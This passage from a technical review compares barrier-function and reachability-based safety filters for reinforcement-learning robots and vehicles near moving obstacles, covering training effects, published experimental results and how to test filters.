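An agent that carries out its own actions collides often at first, so its data include the states and actions that lead to collisions. These collisions are acceptable only in simulation. If a filter corrects the actions, the data contain few dangerous states, and more early attempts get far enough to earn a reward. However, the agent then learns in an environment where the filter brakes for it.

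Computing time also affects the choice. In traffic, Kochdumper and colleagues used their filter only after training. Wang and Althoff, who also worked on that filter, explain that its sets were too inefficient to use during training. Wang and Althoff's own safety layer is fast enough for training, but each check still takes 473 milliseconds on average, so one million checks take about five and a half days on a single processor.

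### Which action to learn from

In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, the agent proposes to coast and the barrier filter brakes at 4 m/s² instead. The training algorithm then has to record which action led to the result. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

- Record the proposed action. According to the data, coasting was safe.
- Record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward because the filter stepped in.
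- Record the executed action. The data correctly show what braking at 4 m/s² does, but nothing about coasting.
- Record the executed action, and also the proposed one with a penalty.

The best option depends partly on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that the recorded actions came from the agent's current policy, so the proposed action should suit them better. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions that the agent did not choose.

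### Why an agent comes to lean on the filter

The filter brakes at 4 m/s² whether the agent proposes to accelerate, coast or brake at 3 m/s². The car ends up in the same state and the agent gets the same reward in all three cases, so the agent has no incentive to start braking by itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this action aliasing.

Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow an action. The paper proves that a perfect critic would give the same value to all unsafe actions that the filter projects to the same safe one. The agent improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate, but that slope is zero in the direction of the filter's correction. The agent can still learn in other directions. For example, it can learn how to steer while the filter controls the brakes.

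A designer can instead treat the filter as the last layer of the agent's network and calculate how the executed action responds to the proposed one. The problem then lies in that response. If the agent changes its proposal from coasting to braking at 1 m/s², the filter still brakes at 4 m/s², so the calculated response is zero. In the paper's experiments, aliasing did more harm in this arrangement. In the other arrangement, errors in an imperfect critic may leave some slope to follow.

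The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight w, the penalty is 16w for proposing to coast, w for braking at 3 m/s², and zero for braking at 4 m/s². This distinguishes better proposals from worse ones, but it also changes the agent's objective. The agent will avoid situations where the filter often steps in, even if they lead to more reward.

The analysis assumes that the safe actions form a convex set. Around a moving obstacle they often don't, because the car can pass on either side of it but not through it. A small change in the agent's proposed action can then switch the correction from one side to the other, which probably makes learning harder still.

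Shao and colleagues trained their drone agent on its proposed actions, without a penalty. The agent needed correcting at most time steps in the tunnel tests, possibly because it had learned to rely on its filter. The crowded tunnels and cautious filters may also be part of the reason.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of intervention on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. They used the same safe set for each kind and tested five learning algorithms, with ten training runs per algorithm. All the filtered agents stayed safe throughout.

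On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and required the fewest interventions. Projection did much worse than replacement when the agent learned from its proposed actions without a penalty. With a penalty, both methods improved and earned more than the average unfiltered agent. Learning from executed actions helped with projection but reduced the reward with replacement.

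Action aliasing, which the 2025 paper analysed, may explain part of this ranking. The nearest safe action is often good enough for the task, so an agent with projection loses little by proposing unsafe actions. But a random safe action is usually worse than one the agent could have chosen itself.

Masking did poorly too, but the test used a crude version that shrinks the full range of actions to a smaller box with the same centre. If a car can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² and must now brake at 4 m/s² or more, every such box includes coasting, so none is safe. The result is therefore weak evidence about masking in general.

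Results on other tasks differ. The survey reports that Ceusters and colleagues got better results on power systems with a fixed fail-safe action than with random replacement. In a driving task, Brosowsky and colleagues found that masking converged slightly faster than projection. Neither task in the 2022 benchmark had moving obstacles, so its ranking may not hold in traffic.

### What filtering during training gains

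Kochdumper and colleagues trained three agents to fly a simulated drone along a path that ran partly through a forbidden region. One agent had no information about the region, another received a penalty for entering it, and the third trained with the reachability filter.

| Agent | Training steps to converge | Entered the forbidden region in training |
|---|---|---|
| No safety information | 400,000 | Yes |
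| Penalty | 2 million | Yes |
| Filter | 400,000 | No |

The penalised agent still entered the forbidden region after training. The filter therefore avoided the need to learn safety from penalties, which was slow and unreliable, but the agent trained with the filter learned no faster than one that ignored safety. Adding the filter after training kept the agent that had ignored safety safe as well, though the agent trained with the filter flew more smoothly. The forbidden region did not move, so the experiment did not test learning to avoid moving obstacles.

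Wang and Althoff trained their agents in moving traffic, using drone recordings of German highways. In each 40-second scenario, they removed one vehicle and gave the agent its starting point and destination. For about the first third of training, the unfiltered agent crashed or left the road almost every time. The filtered agent never caused a collision or left the road, and it converged much faster.

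A test suggests why. With the safety layer on, a car that chose its actions at random still reached its goal in 24 per cent of scenarios, so an untrained agent earns rewards from the beginning, whereas one that crashes within seconds learns mostly what to avoid. The guarantee of legal safety does not rule out collisions caused by other vehicles, which occurred in another 11.5 per cent of scenarios.

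The filtered agent may have had a slightly easier task, because Wang and Althoff removed 464 of the 2,816 scenarios before training it. In those scenarios, the safety layer found no safe plan from the starting position. Still, early crashes were so common without the filter that their removal probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

Krasowski reports a similar pattern across several driving and shipping tasks, where safe agents typically converged at least as fast as agents that learned about safety through the reward.

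### Removing the filter after training

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a barrier filter during training and then remove it. They work with humanoid robots, which have little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state.

Their filter considers only the nearest obstacle, so it can calculate its correction with a formula instead of solving a quadratic program. If the proposed velocity v breaks the barrier condition, the filter replaces it with

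v + (b − a·v) a / |a|².

Here a is the slope of the safety margin h, and b = −αh is the fastest rate at which the margin may fall. If the robot is 1 metre from an obstacle and α is 1 per second, it may approach at no more than 1 m/s. When the agent proposes 1.5 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. The formula is quick enough to filter 4,096 simulated robots at once.

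The barrier condition assumes continuous correction, but the simulator moves in short steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the safety margin shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

They also added a reward term that encourages the agent to propose actions the filter would accept. To separate the two effects, they trained a simple simulated robot in four ways and tested each version in 1,000 random scenes. The table shows how often each version succeeded.

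| Training | Filter on at run time | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When tested without a filter, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent trained without one. This is the clearest evidence that an agent can come to depend on the filter.

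The reward term seems to account for most of the agent's ability to operate without the filter. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate without a run-time filter by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The difference was larger when the robot's motion was randomly disturbed, with success rates of 91.7 per cent for the agent trained with the filter and 87.6 per cent for the one trained without it. The filter also prevented collisions during training and sped up learning.

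On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, a policy trained with both parts avoided obstacles even when the operator's commands would have steered the robot into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, but a policy trained without those parts stumbled on them. All the obstacles in these experiments were stationary.

### Using the filter only as a guide

*DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should experience the consequences of its own actions. Its policy steers the same type of humanoid among moving pedestrians. Ten times a second, the policy chooses how fast to accelerate and turn, and a separate controller moves the legs.

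During training, the simulator carries out whatever action the policy chooses, even if it leads to a collision. A filter using the parabolic barrier calculates how it would have corrected each action, and the policy loses up to 100 points per decision, depending on the size of the correction. Breaking the barrier condition also reduces the policy's positive rewards by up to 25 per cent. Penalties stay at full size, because otherwise an unsafe action could reduce the penalty for a collision. The critic therefore estimates positive and negative rewards separately.

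The filter's optimisation had a solution in 99.6 per cent of cases. It ran 50 times a second, so failures would occur about once every five seconds if they were evenly spread. In training this does little harm, because the algorithm can relax the constraints and continue. A filter on a real robot would need a backup plan for these failures.

Park, Lee and colleagues compared their method with two versions of CBF-RL that they had adapted to moving obstacles. One version adds up the penalties for all nearby obstacles, and the other counts only the penalty for the most critical one. The final stage of training had 20 obstacles. The researchers counted a policy as converged when it averaged at least 95 per cent success over three successive evaluations of 256 walks.

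| Training method | Obstacles up to 0.6 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DODGER | Converged after 114 million steps | Converged after 536 million steps |
| CBF-RL, most critical obstacle | Converged after 277 million steps | 88.5% success, not converged |
| CBF-RL, all obstacles | 72.3% success, not converged | 0.4% success, not converged |

The paper gives no separate collision rates for these three methods. A failed walk may have ended in a collision or run out of time, so the table doesn't show which policy would hit the fewest people.

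The comparison also doesn't show how much DODGER gained from carrying out the agent's own actions, because DODGER's reward scheme and critic differ from those of both versions of CBF-RL. Those two versions differ only in how they combine penalties, and that difference decided whether training converged with the slower obstacles.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence for the main argument. In it, a simulated car drives at a constant speed near a fixed obstacle, and both methods use the same reward scaling. Park, Lee and colleagues compared the states each critic rated as dangerous with an unsafe set computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. DODGER's critic identified 94.7 per cent of the unsafe set, compared with 71.2 per cent for CBF-RL, and had fewer false alarms. A likely reason is that the filter kept the CBF-RL agent away from dangerous states, so its critic had little data about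 them.

This way of learning is practical only in simulation, because 114 million steps at ten decisions a second would take 132 days of walking and involve collisions.

After training, the policy guided a real humanoid robot past five moving pedestrians to its goal without a run-time filter. The barrier value briefly fell below zero three times, but the estimated distance to every pedestrian stayed positive. The detector had mistaken two people for one, and another pedestrian was walking faster than any obstacle in training. A run-time filter would have received the same faulty estimates, so it might have made the robot brake or turn unnecessarily. The test is a demonstration and provides little evidence of how often such a robot would hit someone.

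Removing the filter also gives up its safety guarantee, which holds for a valid run-time filter no matter how badly the agent is trained. Without it, DODGER's policy could make a fatal mistake in an unfamiliar situation even if every pedestrian behaved as assumed.

### Making interventions rarer

A designer can train an agent to need few corrections and still keep the filter. In the CBF-RL experiment, the agent trained with both parts had a success rate of 92.7 per cent with the filter off and 99.0 per cent with it back on.

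*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* cites experiments in which penalties proportional to the filter's correction often worked better than a constant penalty or no penalty. One of those experiments used real quadrotors.

DODGER and CBF-RL use a penalty that levels off for large corrections. In DODGER, the penalty is 22 points for a correction of 0.25 (in m/s² for an acceleration), 63 for 0.5, and 98 for 1. An agent that reduces its correction from 2 to 1 therefore gains less than two points, so the reward is almost flat again for badly unsafe actions. DODGER's other signal helps here because it keeps growing with the size of the violation, up to a limit based on the largest violations in recent training. A squared penalty avoids the flat region, but a few large corrections can then outweigh the rest of the reward.

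The choice of barrier also matters around moving obstacles. In Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu's tests, the shifted cone needed much smaller corrections than the collision cone.

An agent trained with a conservative barrier can also become too cautious. When Park, Lee and colleagues used the collision cone to guide DODGER, the policy succeeded in only 23 per cent of walks, collided in 1 per cent and ran out of time in 76 per cent.

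With a high-order barrier based on distance, the policy still converged, but took 166 million steps instead of 114 million. The trained policy commanded a turn close to the maximum rate 87 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the parabolic barrier. When the robot is heading straight for an obstacle, turning has no immediate effect on the distance barrier's condition, so the filter gives the policy no guidance about which way to turn.

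## Comparing the two methods and testing a filter

A barrier filter and a reachability filter can in principle protect the same states, so we need experiments to show how they differ in practice. Few researchers have run both on the same task. Wang and Althoff did so in what they call the first such comparison for safe reinforcement learning. Their comparison is the most direct experimental support for the view that reachable sets work better around moving obstacles.

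### The highway experiment

The traffic came from the 2,816 highway scenarios that also supplied Wang and Althoff's training data. In each scenario, a simulated car replaces a recorded vehicle. For this test, the car's proposed actions were random, which challenges a filter much more than competent driving would.

Wang had published the barrier filter in 2022. It corrects a single action lasting 0.04 seconds. Its constraints depend on the car's state, and the optimisation is convex only if that state stays fixed, which is a fair approximation for such a short step. To cover a longer horizon, Wang and Althoff solved the problem for one step, estimated the next state with a model of the car and solved the problem again from there. A 4-second horizon takes 100 steps.

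They tested horizons of 0.04, 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 4 seconds and sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Safe:** the car reached its goal or ran out of time.
- **Unsafe:** the car caused a collision or left the road.
- **Infeasible:** the optimisation had no solution, even with relaxed constraints.
- **Collision caused by others:** another vehicle was to blame.

The share of unsafe runs rose as the planning horizon grew with the barrier filter, but was zero at every horizon tested with the reachability filter. Wang and Althoff conclude that reachability suits longer horizons better.

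### What the experiment cannot show

That conclusion holds for these two filters, but it is much weaker evidence about barrier functions in general. A barrier filter normally doesn't need a 4-second horizon, because the designer has already accounted for the future in the function h. The filter corrects one action, measures the new state and corrects the next. In the chained version, the later corrections rely on estimated states instead of measured ones, so errors can accumulate. It would be more informative to compare the barrier filter at 0.04 seconds, as designed, with the reachability filter at 2 seconds. Wang and Althoff discuss only the upward trend.

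Their agent proposes a series of actions at once because a car needs a plan to follow while its computer works on the next one. A filter that can check only 0.04 seconds of a plan is a poor fit for such an agent, whatever its other merits.

The two filters also predicted traffic differently. The barrier filter used the hard-braking rule for vehicles ahead, which misses lane changes, whereas the reachability filter used set-based prediction. We can't tell how much of the difference in their results came from the prediction rather than from the way each filter checked the car's actions. Separating the two effects would require running each filter with the other's prediction method.

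Wang also worked on both filters, so a careless implementation of the barrier filter is unlikely. But the paper presented the reachability filter, and its authors had little reason to improve the older barrier filter. An independent group might have chosen a barrier designed for lane changes.

### What the reachability filter cost

Wang and Althoff also report how all the scenarios ended when the reachability filter corrected random actions over its usual 2-second horizon.

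| Outcome | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| No safe plan at the start, because of speed or distance | 16.5% |
| No safe plan at the start, because of steering | 1.1% |
| Collision caused by another vehicle | 11.5% |
| Goal reached | 23.8% |
| Time ran out | 47.1% |

In more than one scenario in six, the filter had no verified plan at the start, so its safety proof did not apply. Some of these starting positions may have been safe, because the filter shrinks its safe set to a convex shape. Others probably came from drivers following too closely.

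Of the scenarios that started, 14 per cent ended in a collision. Legal safety permits such collisions, even though they can harm passengers.

The filter was also too slow. A check took 473 milliseconds on average, but the car was meant to replan every 400. The simulation evidently paused until each check finished, whereas real traffic would keep moving. Predicting the other vehicles took 185 milliseconds and the two optimisations took 112. Wang and Althoff expect a version written entirely in C++ to run faster. If prediction took 10 milliseconds, as it did in Koschi and Althoff's C++ version, the average check would take about 300, although Koschi and Althoff used a different computer and different traffic.

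### Other comparisons

An earlier report, *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* (Li, 2021), compares barrier functions with Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability outside reinforcement learning, using a simple car model as the example. Li describes the familiar trade-off between the larger safe set of HJ reachability and the lighter computation of a barrier function. The unsafe region in Li's formulation is fixed, so the report provides little information about moving obstacles.

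Barrier functions do better in more recent tests, provided that the barrier accounts for enough of the future. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, object that most barrier filters constrain only the next step and may then have no input that satisfies the condition. Their barrier simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill on its route and takes the smallest safety margin along the way. For a car braking fully towards a wall, this gives the same d − v²/16 as before. The filter always has a solution because braking is always available.

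This filter prevented all collisions when correcting unsafe policies on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection. Xu and colleagues compared it with one-step barriers, an earlier backup barrier and model predictive shielding. Each of these had collisions, lost its guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. In a 115 km test based on recordings of 1,264 vehicles in roundabout traffic, the filtered policies had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers'.

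This is a good result for barriers, but the guarantee requires all the vehicles to cooperate and to broadcast their states and routes without delay. It doesn't cover a pedestrian or a lorry whose driver doesn't cooperate.

In a ground robot test in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026), a planner with an ordinary barrier condition violated safety eight times because its quadratic program had no solution. The other three methods, which all predict further ahead, had no violations. The paper's own method, which imposes the barrier condition on a predicted path, was also the fastest of the four.

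Reachability analysis can give a barrier that foresight. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compared two barriers for keeping a robot arm away from a fixed obstacle, one based on a reachability value and the other on distance. Both prevented collisions. The reachability-based barrier began correcting the arm 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before its closest approach, while the distance-based barrier began only about 0.1 seconds before. The earlier corrections also produced smoother motion.

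*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a barrier filter set-based predictions, which is close to one of the combinations missing from the highway experiment. The filter draws a polygon around each area where a hidden obstacle could be and moves its sides outwards at the obstacle's assumed top speed. It then simulates a backup manoeuvre, which must stay outside the growing polygons and end in a verified safe set. It uses the simulation to derive inequalities that are linear in the current input, so finding the smallest correction is still a quadratic program.

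In randomised tests against five other methods, this filter had the highest success rate under hard safety constraints at every density tested, and it took only milliseconds to compute. The proof covers every motion inside the predicted regions. However, stopping is not enough to satisfy the condition on the final set, because a polygon that keeps growing eventually reaches a stationary robot. The filter must also recheck the robot's state whenever new sensor data change the polygons abruptly, and that check could fail.

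A filter's rule for when to intervene can matter as much as its safety check. Kim and colleagues' review of backup-based filters compares model predictive shielding with a method called gatekeeper. Shielding considers only one time to switch to the backup manoeuvre, right after the agent's next step, whereas gatekeeper tries many switching times and chooses the latest safe one. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper does not intervene in any state where shielding doesn't, and that it may also avoid intervening in other states.

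Suppose a delivery robot needs 4 seconds to cross a lane, and no van can arrive for at least 8. Shielding and gatekeeper both use this prediction, and both use stopping as the backup manoeuvre. Shielding won't let the robot enter, because one more step followed by a stop would leave it standing in the lane. Gatekeeper lets it cross, because it also checks "drive on for 4 seconds, then stop", which ends safely on the other side.

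The intervention rule also explains much of the gap in Römer and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, where the barrier filter pushed the arm off its path. We can therefore learn little about reachable sets or barriers themselves from comparisons that give each method its own predictor and intervention rule.

### Testing the prediction and the robot model

Success rates depend heavily on the vehicle and the scene, so a designer has to test a filter on the intended robot. The test log should include the measured states, the predicted regions, the proposed and executed actions, the solver's status and the computing time for every cycle. With these data, a designer can usually trace a failure to its cause.

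It makes sense to test the obstacle predictions first, because this doesn't require the robot. The designer replays recorded obstacle paths, computes a prediction at each moment and checks whether the obstacle stays inside the predicted region up to the horizon. A prediction fails if the log contains a measured position outside the region stored for that time. An obstacle that leaves the region late in the horizon causes harm only if the robot is still following a plan that relied on that prediction.

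The next step is to compare the obstacle's measured speed and acceleration with the assumed limits. If the measurements exceed the limits, either the limits are too low or the measurements are too noisy. If they don't, the fault is probably in the map or the software. An obstacle that first appears close to the robot, with no earlier prediction, suggests a gap in the sensing or in the phantom obstacles.

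The sample size should be the number of people, not the number of predictions. Tracking one pedestrian for a minute at ten predictions a second produces 600 predictions, but they all describe the same person. If none of 300 independently recorded pedestrians leaves the predicted region, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar pedestrians would leave it.

A barrier filter needs the same test, although it may not store any regions. Its designer can compare the recorded motion with the barrier's assumptions, such as a maximum turning rate. Every turn breaks the assumption of constant velocity used by barriers like the collision cone, so for these the test should measure how sharply and how often people turn.

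The model of the robot also needs testing. Wang and Althoff call for conformance checking, which tests whether the model covers all the behavior recorded from the real vehicle. The recordings should include hard braking and sharp steering, ideally on wet ground and with a full load, because gentle driving rarely reaches the model's limits.

A high braking limit is a cautious assumption for other vehicles but a dangerous one for the robot if its own brakes are weaker. Wang and Althoff list a single maximum of 11.5 m/s², apparently for their own car as well as the others. With that value and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 m/s needs a gap of 21 metres behind one travelling at 25 m/s. If its own braking can reach only 8 m/s², it needs 38 metres.

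A bad model appears in a reachability filter's log as a measured robot state outside the reachable set computed for the executed action. In a barrier filter's log, it appears as a safety margin h that falls faster than the filter calculated. An error in the obstacle's estimated speed can also make h fall faster than calculated. To tell the two errors apart, the designer should repeat the calculation using the obstacle's motion from later measurements.

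### Missing solutions and missed deadlines

Tests should record how often the filter finds no safe action, separating failures at the start, failures while everyone kept to the assumptions, and failures after someone broke them. Wang and Althoff removed scenarios with no safe start before training, which is reasonable for that purpose, but the published results should include those scenarios.

The meaning of a failure depends on the filter. If a designer has proved that a barrier is valid, its quadratic program should always have a solution, so a single failure within the assumptions means there is an error in the proof or the software. With several obstacles, the program may also fail because the separate barriers conflict. For a reachability filter, failing to find a new plan is routine, because the robot can keep following the old one. The log should therefore record how much time is left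 in the old plan. If that time shrinks over several cycles, the robot is getting closer to having no plan to follow.

In Wang and Althoff's software, an emergency planner takes over when the old plan runs out and either brakes or accelerates as hard as possible. Each activation means the filter had no verified plan at that moment, even if no collision occurred.

Many barrier filters add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate its safety condition in return for a penalty. The solver then nearly always reports success, even when the condition is violated. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that the designer has to tune and monitor this penalty. The log should record the size of the slack in every cycle. Any value above the solver's numerical tolerance means the safety condition did not hold in that cycle.

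A filter can miss deadlines even when its average computing time is well below the limit. Suppose a filter has a deadline of 100 milliseconds and takes 40 on average, but needs 250 in one cycle out of 1,000. At ten cycles a second, it misses a deadline about every 100 seconds. The designer should therefore look at the slowest cycles, measured on the robot's own computer and in the most crowded scenes it will face.

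The relevant delay runs from the sensor reading to the command based on it, including detection and prediction. When a reachability filter is late, the robot keeps using old plans and so brakes more often than the traffic requires, which can be seen in the log. A late barrier filter is more worrying because the robot may keep applying a command computed for an earlier state. The designer has to decide beforehand what the robot should do in that case.

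### Collisions and lost progress

Every remaining collision deserves a reconstruction from the log. Its cause is usually one of these:

- The obstacle left its predicted region, so an assumption about it was wrong.
- The robot left its own reachable set, so the model was wrong.
- The filter had no valid solution or finished too late.
- Everything stayed within its limits and the filter still approved the action, which means an error in the proof or the code.
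- The robot was stationary or entitled to the space, and the other party hit it.

Only the last of these clears the robot of blame, and even then not completely. The highway experiment replayed recorded traffic, so the other drivers could not react to the simulated car. A driver who would have braked in reality may have driven straight into it. The simulated car also acted at random, so it may have slowed down for no reason. Some of the collisions attributed to other drivers are therefore probably artefacts of the simulation, and the simulated car may have provoked others.

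One way to find out is to repeat those runs with simulated drivers who react. If a collision still happens, the designer should look at the robot's behaviour, whoever was legally at fault. Published results should give the total number of collisions as well as the number the robot caused.

Safety filters also reduce task success. To measure this effect, the designer runs the same agent in the same scenes with and without the filter, and compares success rates and travel times. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu's comparison of barriers is a good example to follow. They used the same controller and scenes for every barrier, and tuned each barrier's α separately so that none did worse because of a badly chosen setting.

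Their measure of how far a filter changes the controller's commands is also useful. If the limit on acceleration is 5 m/s² and the filter changes the command by 2 m/s², the acceleration part of the correction is 2/5 = 0.4. If the filter also changes the steering by 0.3 of its limit, the total correction is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. A designer choosing a filter should average this total over all runs, not only the successful ones, because successful runs probably need less correction.

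If a filter is too cautious, the log will show corrections in most cycles, or a robot standing still when it has room to move. Excessive caution may explain why 47 per cent of the highway runs ran out of time. The car chose its actions at random in those runs, though, so they are weak evidence of how a trained agent would perform.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the designer knows about the obstacles. If their assumed limits may change while the robot is running, a forward reachability filter is the better choice because it can adapt in its next cycle. If the limits are stable, it can be worth doing the heavy computation beforehand. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that an HJ value function or a barrier takes little computation to use once it exists. Predictive filters need no large safe set in advance, but they have to plan a path each time they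 run.

The choice also depends on the system's dynamics. For linear systems with fixed constraints, designers can compute invariant sets efficiently, and *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds the barrier condition into such sets.

The table matches methods to typical cases with moving obstacles. The guarantees hold only while the assumptions about the obstacles and the robot do.

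| Knowledge of obstacles | Robot | Horizon | Computing budget | Guarantee | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules, with limits on speed and acceleration | Car with a simpler model that encloses its motion | About 2 s, ending in a safe state | Hundreds of milliseconds per check in research software | The car causes no collision | Reachable sets with set-based prediction (Wang and Althoff) |
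| Maximum speed of a person's joints | Arm that stops in a fraction of a second | Until the arm has stopped | About half a millisecond per check | The arm is stationary before any contact | Reachable sets with a full stop (Thumm and Althoff) |
| Maximum speed, with some obstacles hidden | Robot with inputs that enter linearly and a known backup manoeuvre | Length of the backup manoeuvre | Milliseconds per check | No collision with anything inside the predicted regions | Backup barrier with set-based prediction (*OcclusionCBF*) |
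| Fixed limits on speed and turning | Up to five or six state variables, including the obstacle's | Long enough for the calculation to converge | Seconds to minutes beforehand, then milliseconds | Avoids one obstacle if the value function is exact | HJ barrier in relative coordinates (Derajić) |
| Maximum rates of movement and growth, but not the path | Vehicle that handles the same way everywhere | None at run time | Barrier computed beforehand | Avoids one obstacle | Barrier that moves with the obstacle (Wiltz and Dimarogonas) |
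| Nearly constant velocity | Car-like robot | None at run time | One small quadratic program per check | Avoids one obstacle if its velocity is constant | Shifted cone (Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu) |
| States and routes that cooperating vehicles broadcast | Car-like vehicles | Until all vehicles have stopped | Real time, with each vehicle computing its own action | No collision at the instants checked | Backup-horizon barrier (Xu and colleagues) |
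| Recorded paths, but no firm limits | Any robot with a suitable filter | As far ahead as the designer has calibrated | Depends on the filter | A stated probability, if behaviour matches the recordings | Conformal regions with either kind of filter |
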